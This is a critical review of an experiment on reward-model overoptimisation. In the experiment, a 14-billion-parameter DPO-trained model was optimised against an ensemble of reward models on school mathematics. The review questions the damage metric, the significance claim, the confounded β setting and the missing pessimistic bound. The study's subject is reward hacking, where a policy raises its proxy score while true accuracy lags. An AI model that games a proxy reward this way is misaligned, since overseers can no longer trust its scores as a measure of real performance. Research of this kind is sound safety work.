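They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on human preference data with direct preference optimisation, in which a coefficient β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. They made three versions, with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, and trained each further on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three smaller reward models, each trained on its own bootstrap resample of the preference data. They measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

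Their measure of damage divides the learned score and the true accuracy each by its own initial size, then adds up the difference over the training run wherever the scaled score is higher. The total rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering does not justify the reported significance level of under 5%. The same β also set the penalty strength in later training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the conservative first stage.

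The damage measure is also fragile, because dividing by an initial score near zero can greatly inflate small changes. This may explain why the difference swung to about −3 million for the smallest β. The total excludes periods when the difference was negative, which made up most of the training. In those periods, the learned score had risen less than accuracy relative to their starting values.

The proposed explanation also fits the data poorly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the measured variety was almost the same for all three versions, and the responses at high β were slightly closer to the training data.

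The most important limitation for cost bounds is that the later training maximised the reward models' average score without penalising their disagreement. The study therefore did not test a pessimistic bound. Its training was conservative only in keeping the policy close to a reference model, which is a different safeguard.
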